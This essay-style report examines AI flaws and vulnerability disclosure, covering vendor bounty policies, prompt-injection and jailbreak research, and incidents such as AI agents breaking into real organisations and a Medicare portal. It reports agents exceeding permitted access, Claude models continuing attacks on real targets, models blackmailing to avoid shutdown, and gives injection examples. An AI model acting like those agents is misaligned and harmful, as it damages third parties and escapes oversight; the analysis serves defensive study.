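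A jailbreak is a prompt that makes a model ignore its safeguards, and vendors usually treat it differently. If a user gets a chatbot to explain how to make a poison, the vendor's content rules have failed, which may be serious. But the user was allowed to talk to the chatbot and has not read anyone else's files or damaged a system, so it is hard to say whose confidentiality, integrity or availability has suffered.

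### What AI vendors accept

Aim Labs could at least write to a company with an established reporting process. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, looked for such a process at 264 AI vendors. They took the vendors from the market research firm Gartner's lists for nine kinds of AI product, and left out businesses that had only installed a chatbot on their website. For each vendor, they searched the main bug bounty platforms (which pay researchers for valid reports), the standard contact files that websites can publish for security researchers, and the wider web, then checked the vendor's own site.

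They found no reporting channel at 96 of the 264 companies (36%). Another 40% ran a bounty programme, 16% accepted reports without paying for them, and the rest offered little more than an email address. A company without a public channel may still test its products internally or hire outsiders to do so. Vendors that build the underlying models matter most here, and they were the least likely to lack a channel. Only 8% of them had none, compared with 68% of vendors that sell data science platforms.

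Far fewer vendors, only 48 (18%), mentioned AI vulnerabilities in their policies. The table gives Piao and colleagues' counts of how often those policies put some of the main kinds of flaw in or out of scope.

| Kind of flaw | In scope | Out of scope |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to data | 9 | 0 |
| Model extraction (copying the model itself) | 9 | 1 |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
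| Jailbreaking | 3 | 8 |
| Hallucination (false statements presented as fact) | 1 | 6 |

The numbers are small enough that a few policies could change any row, but the order makes sense. Vendors nearly always accept reports of stolen data or stolen models. They become more reluctant as the harm has less to do with computer systems and more to do with the model's output.

The vendors gave several reasons for their exclusions. Eight wanted a demonstrable security impact, and seven regarded the behaviour as expected of a language model. Five excluded problems that researchers could not reproduce reliably, four accepted the risk as low, and two, including OpenAI, said that they could not simply patch the problem.

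Asking for a security impact applies the CVE definition, but asking that a problem be reproducible or easy to patch tests whether the vendor's process can handle the report. An attack that works one time in ten is still worth making if the attacker can send a thousand emails. Conventional software also has intermittent flaws, and security teams usually still treat them as flaws.

In the policies that Piao and colleagues collected up to August 2025, the largest developers differed in how they handled the problems they excluded. Google explained that a jailbreak affects only the user's own session and that fully preventing jailbreaks "may be completely infeasible", and it sent reports of abuse to a separate channel. Anthropic invited reports about model safety and ran a bounty programme for universal jailbreaks, which work on many kinds of forbidden request. Microsoft published a table for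 rating the severity of AI flaws and revised its AI rules more often than any other vendor. OpenAI excluded problems it could not fix directly.

Vendors' rules on what counts as a vulnerability change quickly. Piao and colleagues counted 205 AI-related changes at 46 vendors between 2018 and August 2025. In October 2025 Google opened a bounty programme specifically for its AI products. The programme pays most for attacks that make an assistant act against its user, for example by unlocking the front door, but it still excludes jailbreaks.

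Google's point about the user's own session is sound for a chatbot but weaker for an agent. A person who jailbreaks an agent with a command line and internet access can direct it at other people's computers, so the harm can reach beyond the attacker's own session. A vendor that classifies every jailbreak as a content issue would miss such attacks, even though the result may be an ordinary break-in.

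### Whether AI vulnerabilities are special

Piao and colleagues describe two views of these decisions. On the first, AI vulnerabilities are special because attackers exploit patterns that a model learned from data, which security specialists have not traditionally had to defend. Vendors would therefore need policies written for AI. On the second, only the outcome matters. A command that leaks private data is a vulnerability whether it exploits a database or a language model, so existing policies already cover it.

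There is a good case for the second view. It explains why EchoLeak got a CVE so readily, and the bounties are largely consistent with it. Of the 33 programmes with public prices for AI flaws, 20 paid the same as for conventional flaws of equal severity. Nine paid more than for most conventional flaws and four paid less, but none exceeded its top conventional reward. The view might also explain why 115 of the 264 vendors had a policy or contact that did not mention AI, although some of them may not have considered AI at all.

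A policy restricted to security outcomes leaves out much of what goes wrong with AI. Piao and colleagues examined 320 publicly recorded incidents involving the vendors in their study and found that most concerned content, such as misinformation. Such a policy doesn't cover those incidents, and perhaps shouldn't. The gap is more awkward for agents, because a vendor that asks only whether somebody broke the security of its own product has nothing to report when its agent attacks a third party's server. The product worked, and the damage was to someone else's system. Several of the 2026 incidents were of this kind, and in some of them the developer's own sandbox had no new flaw either.

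### Claude in a misconfigured test

After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face intrusion on 21 July, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs from its own hacking tests in which Claude could have reached the internet. It found six in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to real systems, belonging to three organisations (Anthropic, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, 2026).

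In the tests, as in ExploitGym, Claude had to break into a machine and retrieve a secret. Anthropic had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but the machines did have access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that provided the test environment. Claude never had to break out of the test environment, and it needed only basic techniques, such as guessing weak passwords, to break into the organisations it found.

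In the most serious case, Claude Opus 4.7 was supposed to attack a fictional company that shared its name with a real website. In four runs it attacked the real company instead, collecting login credentials and reaching a database with several hundred rows of live data. In another test, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in a public software registry, where it stayed for about an hour. Fifteen real systems downloaded and ran the package, and Claude used credentials from one of them to get further into a security company's infrastructure. In the third case, an internal research model scanned roughly 9,000 targets before breaking into one company's application.

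A vulnerability record could hold very little of this. A weak password is a vulnerability in the broad sense, but it belongs to one organisation's setup, and CVE entries describe products that many people use. If the application in the third case is sold to other customers, its maker could publish an entry with the affected versions and a severity score, but the entry would be the same if a person had found the flaw. The internet connection in Irregular's test environment was a mistake in how two companies had set up a test, so there was no product to list and no patch for others to install.

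The missing part would interest anyone deciding whether to run these models. Opus 4.7 recognised in all four runs that its target was real, but this did not make it stop. Mythos 5 reasoned early on that publishing the package would be unacceptable on the real internet, then convinced itself on poor evidence that it was in a simulation. The research model stopped once it concluded that the target was real. Anthropic is cautious about inferring an improvement from these three cases, which were not a controlled comparison, and would need more tests to be confident.

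Anthropic considers the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure", where the harness is the software and environment in which the model runs. There is a fair case for this, since Claude had false information about where it was and was doing its assigned task. But the behaviour of Opus 4.7 after it recognised a real company is hard to attribute to a network setting, and Anthropic says the lengths to which Mythos 5 went fell short of ideal behaviour. Anthropic is also classifying its own incidents, and was discussing an outside review with METR at the time.

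Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500. The total includes every run in which internet access was possible, and most of those runs may never have brought Claude near a real target, so this figure is not the rate at which Claude attacks real systems when it encounters them.

### Hacking in search of a statistic

Anthropic asked the model to break into something in its tests, but in other cases agents tried to hack websites while doing research. OpenAI had its models look up obscure figures, such as the cost of medicines in Australia or the average earnings in 2014 of Americans with a master's degree.

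Transluce, a non-profit AI research lab, found traces of this activity in the public records of urlquery.net, a security service that opens web pages on a visitor's behalf. *Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026) reports that agents used the service to get around restrictions on their internet access. The records contain about 30,000 scans from November 2025 to September 2026 that may have come from agents. On three occasions, the agents tried to hack providers of public data: the University of New Mexico, the statistics site Data USA and the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. The paper links at least some of the activity to groups of agents that other researchers had traced to OpenAI.

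A week later, the same team described two more failed attempts, on a US Department of Education website and on Library and Archives Canada. *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites* (2026) also reports that agents aggressively probed many other government sites. This probing stopped short of hacking but sometimes broke the sites' usage policies. The team found no case in these records of agents obtaining information that was not already public.

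On 25 September, OpenAI itself disclosed that its agents had used public information on two websites of the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial regulator, and data from the Census Bureau. Huamani and Burke (2026), in *OpenAI says its models engaged with US government websites*, report that OpenAI found no evidence of a compromise or vulnerability at the regulator. The company added that notifying an organisation does not mean there was a security incident.

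OpenAI's distinction is reasonable, within limits. If an agent reads a public page in a way the site's owner dislikes, the site's security is intact. A failed hacking attempt also leaves no vulnerability to record, since the site resisted it. urlquery.net was opening web pages, which is its purpose. Months of activity across dozens of sites might therefore produce no CVE entry.

A developer learns something important when its agent tries to hack a database to find a statistic, even if the attempt fails. The US agencies' definition of a control incident handles such cases better because it depends more on what the agent does than on what happens to the target. But the definition only works if the operator has set limits and someone can tell which operator's agent it was. Some of the activity that Transluce found, for example, cannot be clearly attributed to OpenAI.

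The problem also does not seem to be confined to one developer. Volunteers writing for Transluce's *Incident Investigations* in October reported that models in the MiniMax, GLM and Grok families had tried to get past checks meant to block bots while taking public benchmarks. They did not establish that any attempt succeeded. A vulnerability record ties a flaw to a particular product, so it would be an odd place to record behavior that models from several unrelated companies may share.

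### The Medicare portal

One attempt on a government site did succeed. Early on 19 June 2026, Australian time, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending failed to obtain non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then turned to a statistics portal run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. It got in and retrieved both public and non-public files. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on emails and text messages tabled in Australia's parliament, the agent was internal and lacked the usual safeguards of a public model.

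The Australian government made the intrusion public in late September. *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization* (Smalley and Greig, 2026) reports that the agents did not reach individuals' medical records and that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the incident "obviously unacceptable". OpenAI apologised and identified four agencies whose sites its models had accessed in June, according to *OpenAI apologises to Australia and names four agencies its models accessed* (Stanciuc, 2026). The company called the episode "a new kind of cyber incident" in *How we will do better for Australia* (OpenAI, 2026).

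OpenAI's first message to Services Australia, emailed on 10 September to an inbox for tip-offs from the public, had been less striking. In it, OpenAI reported a "security vulnerability" and explained that a model had found a way to make the server carry out instructions without a password, had read parts of some internal files and had created a small test file. Information Age reports that nobody at the agency noticed the email for almost 36 hours. Staff then handled it like any other report of a flaw, and spent several days checking that the vulnerability existed. They confirmed it on 15 September with help from the specialists who test the agency's defences. The prime minister's office and the national cybersecurity officials learned of the break-in nine days after the email arrived.

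Services Australia has separate routes for reporting weaknesses and attacks. Its page *Report a cyber security system risk* is for people who have noticed a possible weakness. The agency asks them not to test or try to access its systems, and refers anyone reporting a cyber-attack to the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's cyber intelligence agency. OpenAI's message described a weakness, but its agent had found it by breaking in.

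The label explains only part of the delay. OpenAI had documented the intrusion by 12 August but took another four weeks to write, and a careful reader could have seen that the email described an intrusion. Still, staff who find a message about a vulnerability in a vulnerability inbox will naturally start by checking whether the flaw is real. If the message reported a break-in, they would be more likely to start by asking whether the intruder was still there and what it had taken.

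A vulnerability record could describe the flaw itself quite thoroughly. It would state that the server accepted commands through a public page without a login, how severe this was, and which version fixed it. If the portal runs on a commercial product, other customers would need that information urgently. If the agency built the software only for itself, the flaw would probably not belong in the CVE catalogue, and the agency could simply repair it.

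The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about harm from AI systems, has almost the opposite information about the break-in. Its entry gives the date and the agent's research task, and records that the agent repeatedly circumvented access blocks, read non-public files and wrote files to an internal server. A developer could learn from the entry what kind of task led an agent to break in, but an administrator elsewhere could not learn whether their own server has the same vulnerability.

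Repairing the portal protects that portal but doesn't stop the agent from targeting other systems. The Institute of Health and Welfare had already kept the agent out of its non-public data that morning, and the agent then tried another agency. According to Transluce's records, agents tried to hack the Institute again on 20 and 21 June.

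## Repair: patching code compared with changing a model

Services Australia could fix the vulnerability in its statistics portal by changing the portal's code. The agent that found the vulnerability is harder to change. Its developer can retrain the model, filter its inputs and outputs, give it firmer instructions or restrict its access. These measures usually make unwanted behaviour rarer, but they seldom rule it out.

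### An injection flaw in a database query

Many programs use a language called SQL to query databases. In an SQL injection, an attacker types a piece of SQL into a form that expects ordinary text. Suppose a library's website lets members search their own loans by title. When member 4051 types a title, the program pastes it between the quotation marks at the end of this command:

`SELECT title FROM loans WHERE member = 4051 AND title = '...'`

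A member who types `' OR '1'='1` gets a list of everybody's loans. The first quotation mark ends the title early, so the database treats the rest as part of the command, and every record matches because 1 always equals 1.

To repair this fault, a programmer first reproduces it by typing the same text, which gives the same result every time. The programmer then traces the text from the form to the line that pastes it into the command, and rewrites that line as a parameterised query. The program now sends the database a command with a gap where the title belongs, and sends the typed text separately. The database parses the command before filling the gap, so it treats the typed text only as a title to search for.

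Regression tests then check that the change hasn't broken anything that used to work. The programmer adds the attack to these tests, along with an innocent title that contains an apostrophe, such as *The Handmaid's Tale*. If everything passes, the library installs the new version, and no title can get an attack through that line of code, however cleverly it is written.

Programmers still write code that is open to SQL injection. Anthropic (2026) keeps a public dashboard of flaws that its Claude models have found, including CVE-2026-26980, a critical SQL injection flaw in the publishing software Ghost that let a visitor without an account read anything in the database. A patch closes only one hole, and OpenAI's repairs of 5 and 6 July did not stop its agents from finding another, but the patched hole stays closed.

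### A prompt injection in an email agent

OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an attack on Atlas, a browser with a built-in agent. The attacker sends the user an email with instructions to write a resignation letter to the user's chief executive. Later the user asks the agent to draft an out-of-office reply. The agent finds the email while working, follows the instructions and resigns on the user's behalf.

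The developer again starts by reproducing the fault. But language models usually choose each word partly at random, so the same email might fool the agent on one run and not on the next. The developer therefore has to measure how often the email works. If it works one time in ten, there is a 12% chance that it will fail twenty times in a row (0.9^20 ≈ 0.12). To show with 95% confidence that it works less than 1% of the time, the developer needs about 300 runs with no successes, and those runs cover only this email and this task.

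Finding the cause of a failure is harder in an AI agent than in ordinary software, because the agent's behaviour comes from a huge number of learned values, called weights, and no single one contains the mistake. Sinha and colleagues note that common software vulnerabilities tend to come from specific, isolated errors, whereas it is often difficult to say why an AI model failed.

The general reason is better understood. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, explains it in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025). A database handles commands and data differently, so a parameterised query can keep them apart. A language model receives the user's request and an attacker's email as one stream of text and predicts what comes next. Developers can label the email as data or train the model to give it less weight, but nothing inside the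 model enforces the boundary between data and instructions. David C concludes that prompt injection may never be fully preventable the way SQL injection is.

OpenAI had already trained a model to find prompt injections, and this automated attacker discovered the resignation email. To repair the agent, OpenAI trained a new version to resist the attacks that still worked. It also used records of those attacks to improve the monitoring and instructions around the agent.

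Regression testing is also less certain, because retraining changes weights that the model uses for everything else. The developer must check that the agent still writes good out-of-office replies and hasn't started to ignore harmless requests. Shipping the fix, however, is easier than with much conventional software. OpenAI had already given the retrained model to every Atlas user when it announced the work in December 2025, though it wrote that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'".

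### What happens when attackers adapt

Retraining has produced large improvements. OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (July 2026) reported that GPT-5.6 Sol failed one-sixth as often as the company's best model from four months earlier on its hardest test of direct prompt injections. One class of attack that had worked more than 95% of the time on GPT-5.1 now worked less than 10% of the time. The company's latest automated attacker, also called GPT-Red, succeeded with 0.05% of its direct injections.

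The last figure is the least informative, because OpenAI had used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. The test scenarios were new, but an attacker the model hadn't been trained against might do better. OpenAI's technical paper, also called *GPT-Red* (2026), acknowledges that the attacker had less training on attacks that unfold over several messages or use images.

Earlier defences often failed because their developers tested them against a fixed list of attacks, whereas a real attacker who fails can try something else. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reports breaking 12 well-known defences, fully or substantially, by adapting the attacks to each one. People can adapt their attacks too. *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), describes a contest in which more than 400 people made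 over 250,000 attempts to hijack agents. They succeeded at least once against all 13 models, including models from the Claude 4.5 and GPT-5 families, according to *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026).

*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested ten defences on five models, first against a fixed attack and then against an attacker that could revise its text over six rounds. One defence, PIGuard, which filters what the agent reads, stopped every fixed attack. Once the attacker adapted, 28% of attacks succeeded on GPT-4o-mini, an old and small model, and 4.6% on Gemini 2.5 Flash. PIGuard also removed so much harmless text that agents completed between a quarter and a half fewer ordinary tasks.

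The attacks' success also depended on how the user worded the request. With PIGuard on GPT-4o-mini, the adaptive attacks succeeded 17% of the time when the user specified exactly what to do, but 54% of the time when the user let the material the agent read determine what to do, as in "do all the tasks on my to-do list". This is a problem for email agents, because people use them largely to avoid giving exact instructions.

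The models in that study are weaker than the best models of late 2026. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026), from Google DeepMind, tests newer ones. It uses 100 scenarios in which an attacker tries to make an agent use a tool unrelated to its task. Groups of AI agents made up to 320 attempts per scenario to find text that would work. The table gives the share of scenarios in which they succeeded.

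| Model under attack | Gemini 3.6 Flash attacking, 150 attempts | Gemini 4 Argon attacking, 150 attempts | Gemini 4 Argon attacking, 320 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 83% | 97% | 99% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 24% | 66% | 90% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 0% | 13% | 34% |
| Kimi K3 | 91% | 95% | 99% |
| GLM-5.3 | 92% | 99% | 99% |

Gemini 4 Argon is far more robust than the other models, so developers are making progress, but its score depends on how strong the attacker is. Three weaker Gemini models failed to break it in any scenario within 150 attempts, and an evaluator who had only those models might have concluded that the problem was solved. A stronger attacker then broke it in 13 scenarios, although its weights had not changed. The repaired library website does not have this weakness, because a parameterised query works equally well whatever the attacker's skill.

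These figures probably overstate the danger to customers. Kurakin and colleagues turned off the protections that Google puts around its models, and the unwanted actions were mostly harmless, such as logging someone's blood pressure. A model might refuse to do something obviously malicious. In a smaller trial on different scenarios, the team left these protections on and used GLM-5.3 to attack Gemini 3.6 Flash. The attacks succeeded in 6 of 80 scenarios within 25 attempts.

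A single failure rate can also hide large differences between settings. VentureBeat reports Anthropic's figures for Claude Opus 4.6, a model from February 2026. When the agent operated a graphical interface without extra safeguards, a single attack attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and at least one of 200 attempts succeeded in 78.6% of cases. If each attempt had an independent 17.8% chance of success, at least one of 200 would almost certainly succeed, so some cases must have been much harder to break than others. Safeguards reduced the 200-attempt figure to 57.1%. In a restricted coding environment, all 200 attempts failed.

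A failed attack does not prove that a defence works. *RAISED* (2026), which presents a method for training models to resist prompt injection, reports an adaptive attack that made no progress against most set-ups. The researchers did not treat this as evidence for their method, because the attack's search may have been too weak to get started. They claim only that the method resists fixed attacks.

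### Training on the test

When an agent misbehaves without an attacker, the developer can recreate the situation and train the model to behave well in it. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) examines how far such training carries over to other situations.

Anthropic found in 2025 that models from several companies sometimes behaved very badly in fictional dilemmas, for example by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. Kutasov and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4 in three scenarios where it could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. It took the harmful action an average of 22% of the time.

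The researchers first trained Sonnet 4 on similar dilemmas, which they called an obvious first step. They had Claude generate tens of thousands of dilemmas and kept about 10,000 transcripts in which the model resisted the temptation. Training on these lowered the rate only to 15%. When the model also discussed its ethical reasons in the transcripts, the rate fell to about 3%, and almost three times as much of this data lowered it to about 1%.

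The training did not reduce misbehaviour in separate automated audits, which put the model in other kinds of situation. If the three scenarios had been the only test, the repair would have looked successful. Kutasov and colleagues consider this kind of repair dangerous because it makes the problem harder to detect without doing much to solve it. A programmer could cheat in a similar way by adding a line that checks for the test's input and returns the expected answer. A colleague could find that line by reading the code, but nobody can read a model's weights in the same way.

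This has affected released models too. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on such dilemmas, and its blackmail rate fell almost to zero. But it still misbehaved much more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5 in situations very different from those in its training.

A different set of examples worked better. In these, a user faces an ethical dilemma and asks the model for advice, so the model has no chance to do anything wrong itself. About 3 million tokens of these examples improved the model's results on the three scenarios as much as 85 million tokens of the earlier dilemmas, and the model also did better on an audit. The quality of the answers also mattered. When the researchers skipped the step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how it should behave, the rate was 19% instead of about 1%.

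One advantage of changing a model over changing code is that good training can improve behaviour in situations nobody thought to include, whereas fixing one unsafe query doesn't fix the next. But it is hard to know when training has done this. Both kinds of training did well on the original scenarios, and only the separate audits showed the difference between them.

The team also considered whether Claude's other training had rewarded bad behaviour, but concluded that the main cause was a gap in Claude 4's safety training. That training had consisted mostly of ordinary chats, with almost no cases in which the model could use tools. This diagnosis is useful, but it does not identify which weights produced the blackmail. The experiments used older models and fictional situations, so they do not show how much a similar change would have helped with OpenAI's research model in July.

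### Changing what surrounds the model

Developers can also change a model's behaviour without changing its weights. In preliminary experiments that OpenAI ran after the Hugging Face incident, the company's standard instructions and software could cut attempts to compromise infrastructure by a factor of more than 100. The technical report attributes this result to the ChatGPT set-up in one passage and to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, in another. Neither passage gives the underlying rates or the number of runs.

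A hundredfold reduction is impressive for a change that involves no retraining, and it may be enough for someone running one agent. It is less reassuring for a company running tens of thousands. About 700 agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face, and dividing that number by a hundred gives seven. This is only a rough estimate of how many would have taken part, because the agents recruited one another. Seven agents might never have found each other, or one of them might have posted the stolen credentials for others to use.

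OpenAI also tried its "auto-review" system, in which a second model checks risky actions before the agent carries them out. It would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run OpenAI tested, but the reviewer is itself a model and can make mistakes.

Ordinary code can give firmer protection when the forbidden outcome is easy to define. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a test in which an adaptive attacker tried to extract secrets from models with nine different defences. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. The one that held was a check in the application's own code, which inspected each answer before delivering it and let no secrets through in 15,000 attacks. This works if developers can specify what the secret looks like. A similar check for the resignation letter would be hard to write,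 because an employee might really want to send one.

Other designs limit which actions an agent can take, however the model interprets the text it reads. Ma and colleagues found that these designs resisted adaptive attacks best, but often made the agent less useful. CaMeL, the most effective defence overall, also reduced ordinary usefulness the most on four of the five models. Such limits reduce what an attacker gains by confusing the model, though the model remains as easy to confuse as before.

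### Software that nobody can patch, or nobody has patched

A security professional might object that this comparison makes conventional software look easier to fix than it is, because it also has unpatchable flaws, such as Spectre. Another example from Sinha and colleagues is the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP), which the internet's networks use to share which addresses they can reach. In its basic form, BGP lets a network announce addresses that don't belong to it. In 2008 a Pakistani telecoms company trying to block YouTube within Pakistan accidentally announced YouTube's addresses to the rest of the world, making the site unreachable for much of the internet for about two hours.

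BGP is too entrenched to replace, so engineers add checks where they can and rely on several layers of protection. For AI, Sinha and colleagues suggest treating an unpatchable weakness as a general class and each specific way of exploiting it as a separate vulnerability. Microsoft more or less did this in its entry for EchoLeak.

The comparison with BGP is only partly fair. Engineers know that BGP lacks a reliable way to check who may announce an address, and they have developed methods for doing this. The hard part is persuading thousands of independent networks to adopt them. The developer of an email agent controls its own model and could quickly deploy a fix for prompt injection, but nobody knows of one that leaves the agent useful. Research on adversarial examples, the slightly altered inputs that fool image classifiers, gives little reason to expect one soon. According to Sinha and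 colleagues, researchers have made little progress against adversarial examples in over a decade.

The objection is stronger for available patches that users have not installed. Developers who host their own models have an advantage here because they can replace a model for every customer at once. Developers of open-weight models, such as Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, cannot do this because users download and run the models themselves, and the developers cannot recall copies already in use.

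Maintainers of open-source programs also face a large backlog of unfixed flaws. In April 2026 Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, in which it and its partners use its Mythos models to search important software for vulnerabilities. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, reports VulnCheck's analysis of Anthropic's public ledger of these findings, which listed 217 flaws as fixed and 4,866 more as reported to maintainers. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) adds that Anthropic had recorded nearly 12,000 new findings since September, but only 15 more fixes.

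Those figures may overstate the backlog. Anthropic's dashboard counts 629 patched flaws out of 5,087 reported by 2 November, or 12%. VulnCheck had noticed a similar mismatch in September, when the dashboard showed 421 patched flaws and the ledger showed 202. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, notes that the ledger leaves out flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco find and quietly fix in their own products. Even on the dashboard's higher count, maintainers had yet to patch about seven out of eight reported flaws.

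The main shortage is of people. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reports that by October the company's models had found more than 29,000 possible flaws, and the company had managed to review about 6,000 of them by hand. Maintainers then have to check the reports they receive, some of which are wrong. According to VulnCheck, the maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 published reports from Anthropic's scanning service.

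AI might eventually write the missing patches, but in mid-2026 it was not yet reliable. In *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet asked ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to repair six serious flaws. The models rarely succeeded completely, often leaving some routes to a flaw open or changing how the program behaved. Newer models may do better. The study counted a patch as successful only if it closed every known way of exploiting the flaw and introduced no unwanted changes. Programmers can apply this demanding standard to code, but nobody can draw up a comparable list of exploits for a model, because an attacker can phrase a malicious email in endless ways.

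The objection is correct that much conventional software doesn't get fixed promptly, and a company with an old, unpatched server may be in more danger than one with a well-trained email agent. But this doesn't show that the two kinds of repair achieve the same thing. Most of the flaws in Anthropic's ledger are still unfixed, but programmers already know how to fix them, and each can come off the list once they do. Retraining an email agent leaves a failure rate that the developer can only estimate and that may rise when attackers get better models.

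This weakens the case for judging agent developers mainly by their response. A developer could retrain its model within days of a report, announce the change and update every customer, and the agent might still occasionally send a resignation letter. Customers would need to know roughly how often that happens and what else the agent could do with its access. David C advises them that if a system cannot tolerate the remaining risk, it may not be a good use for a language model.

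## Estimating flaws and capabilities nobody has found yet

Customers who want to know how often an email agent will fail have to account for failures nobody has seen yet. A developer testing a new model has a similar problem, because the sandbox must contain the agent before the test has measured what the agent can do. Both must estimate what they haven't seen from a limited number of tests. Statisticians have methods for this, and software testers have borrowed some of them. These methods make assumptions about how tests relate to one another and to real use, and those assumptions often don't hold for agents.

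### What a clean result allows

Suppose an agent fails with the same probability p on every run, and no run affects any other. The chance that n runs all go well is then (1 − p)^n. A long series without failures is very unlikely when p is large, so a tester who sees one can rule out large values of p, by convention those that would produce such a series less than 5% of the time. Setting (1 − p)^n equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives roughly 3/n, so after n runs without a failure, the tester can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

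So after 3,000 clean runs, the rate could still be as high as 0.1%, or 1,000 failures in a million uses. The rule gives only an upper limit, so the true rate may be much lower. To lower that limit to one failure in a million, the tester would need 3 million clean runs. That is practical for a small piece of code, but not for an agent that spends hours on each task.

Smaller tests easily miss rare failures. Anthropic found six break-ins in 141,006 runs, and at that rate about 88% of 3,000-run tests would show none. The rule also doesn't account for severity, so a thousand unwanted calendar entries count the same as a thousand forwarded mailboxes, even though the entries are a nuisance and the forwarding would be a serious breach.

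### The chance that the next flaw is new

Testers who do find failures can use how often each one recurs to estimate the chance that the next will be new. Suppose agents escape from a sandbox 200 times, and 30 of the escape routes are used only once. The chance that the next escape will use a new route is then about 30/200, or 15%. This is the Good-Turing estimate, the number of flaws seen exactly once divided by the total number of observations. Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed it while breaking German ciphers in the Second World War.

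To see why it works, imagine the 200 escapes arrived in a random order. The last one would have been new only if no other escape used its route, and that is true of 30 of the 200.

Marcel Böhme brought this method to fuzzing, in which a tool feeds a program huge numbers of generated inputs to see whether any crash it. In *Assurance in Software Testing* (2018), he describes meeting a company whose fuzzer helps certify medical devices. The certification scheme had no rule for how much fuzzing was enough or how large a risk of undiscovered flaws was acceptable. Individual researchers decided when to stop, mostly from experience.

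Böhme argues that statistics can do better than this even when a system's behaviour does not change smoothly. The old objection, which he takes from the computer scientist John Rushby, is that an engineer can test a bridge under a few loads and infer how it will behave under others, because its behaviour changes smoothly, while software can work perfectly on one input and fail on the next. Ecologists face the same difficulty in a rainforest, where the insects they have caught do not physically resemble the ones they have missed. They can still estimate roughly how many species are left from the number they have caught only once.

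In *STADS*, Böhme (2018) tried this on libjpeg-turbo, a widely used program for reading images. He ran a fuzzer on it for a week and counted paths, the sequences of steps that the program can take. After 12 hours and 63.6 million inputs, 447 paths had occurred exactly once, so the chance that the next input would take a new path was about 7 in a million. Twelve hours later, it was below 1 in a million. Any input that crashed the program would have counted as a new path, so these figures are also upper limits on the chance that the next input would reveal a crash. The fuzzer found no crashes during the week.

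A related formula estimates how many paths remain undiscovered. After 24 hours, 95 paths had occurred once and 42 twice, which gives an estimate of 95²/(2 × 42), or about 107. But the fuzzer found roughly 300 more in the next six days. The error is small as a share of all paths, because the fuzzer had found about 94% of them after 24 hours instead of the estimated 98%. It matters more to a security team, which is interested in the paths not yet found.

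### Sparse and dense vulnerabilities

Knowing roughly how many flaws remain does not settle whether fixing one more is worthwhile. Eric Rescorla, a security engineer, argued in *Is Finding Security Holes a Good Idea?* (2005) that a defender who finds a flaw prevents harm only if an attacker would otherwise have found the same one. Two people searching a program with many flaws will seldom find the same one. Publishing the flaw also informs attackers before many users have installed the patch. Rescorla examined the records of several products and found no clear evidence that flaws became scarcer as the software aged.

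A year later, Andy Ozment and Stuart Schechter's *Milk or Wine* found such evidence in seven and a half years of data on OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers put unusual effort into security. Reports of flaws present at the start of the study became significantly less frequent. Progress was slow, however, and the median lifetime of these flaws was at least 2.6 years. The result may not carry over to programs whose developers take less care.

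In 2014 the security writer Bruce Schneier concluded that vulnerabilities are plentiful, which would mean that patching them one at a time does little to slow attackers. But he added that some flaws are much easier to find than others, so tools and coding practices that remove whole classes of easy flaws can do a lot of good. The same year Dan Geer, another security specialist, proposed that the US government buy vulnerabilities for ten times what anyone else would pay and publish them all. He recognised that this would work only if vulnerabilities were sparse, because removing one flaw out of six thousand makes no difference.

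Suppose a sandbox has 20 ways out, and an agent finds each with probability 0.1, independently of the others. Its chance of finding at least one is 1 − 0.9^20, or 87.8%. If the developer closes one route, the chance falls only to 86.5%. If there were only two routes to begin with, the same work would nearly halve the chance, from 19% to 10%. A single change that closed ten of the 20 routes would lower the chance to 65%, which illustrates Schneier's point about classes of flaws.

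These numbers are illustrative. Nobody has measured how many routes lead out of a real sandbox, and real routes differ in difficulty. Finding one may also help an agent find another.

Whether flaws are sparse or dense also depends on who is looking. Many of the Artifactory flaws that JFrog published after the July attack had probably been there all along. Flaws in the program may have seemed sparse to the people who searched it before then, and dense to thousands of persistent agents.

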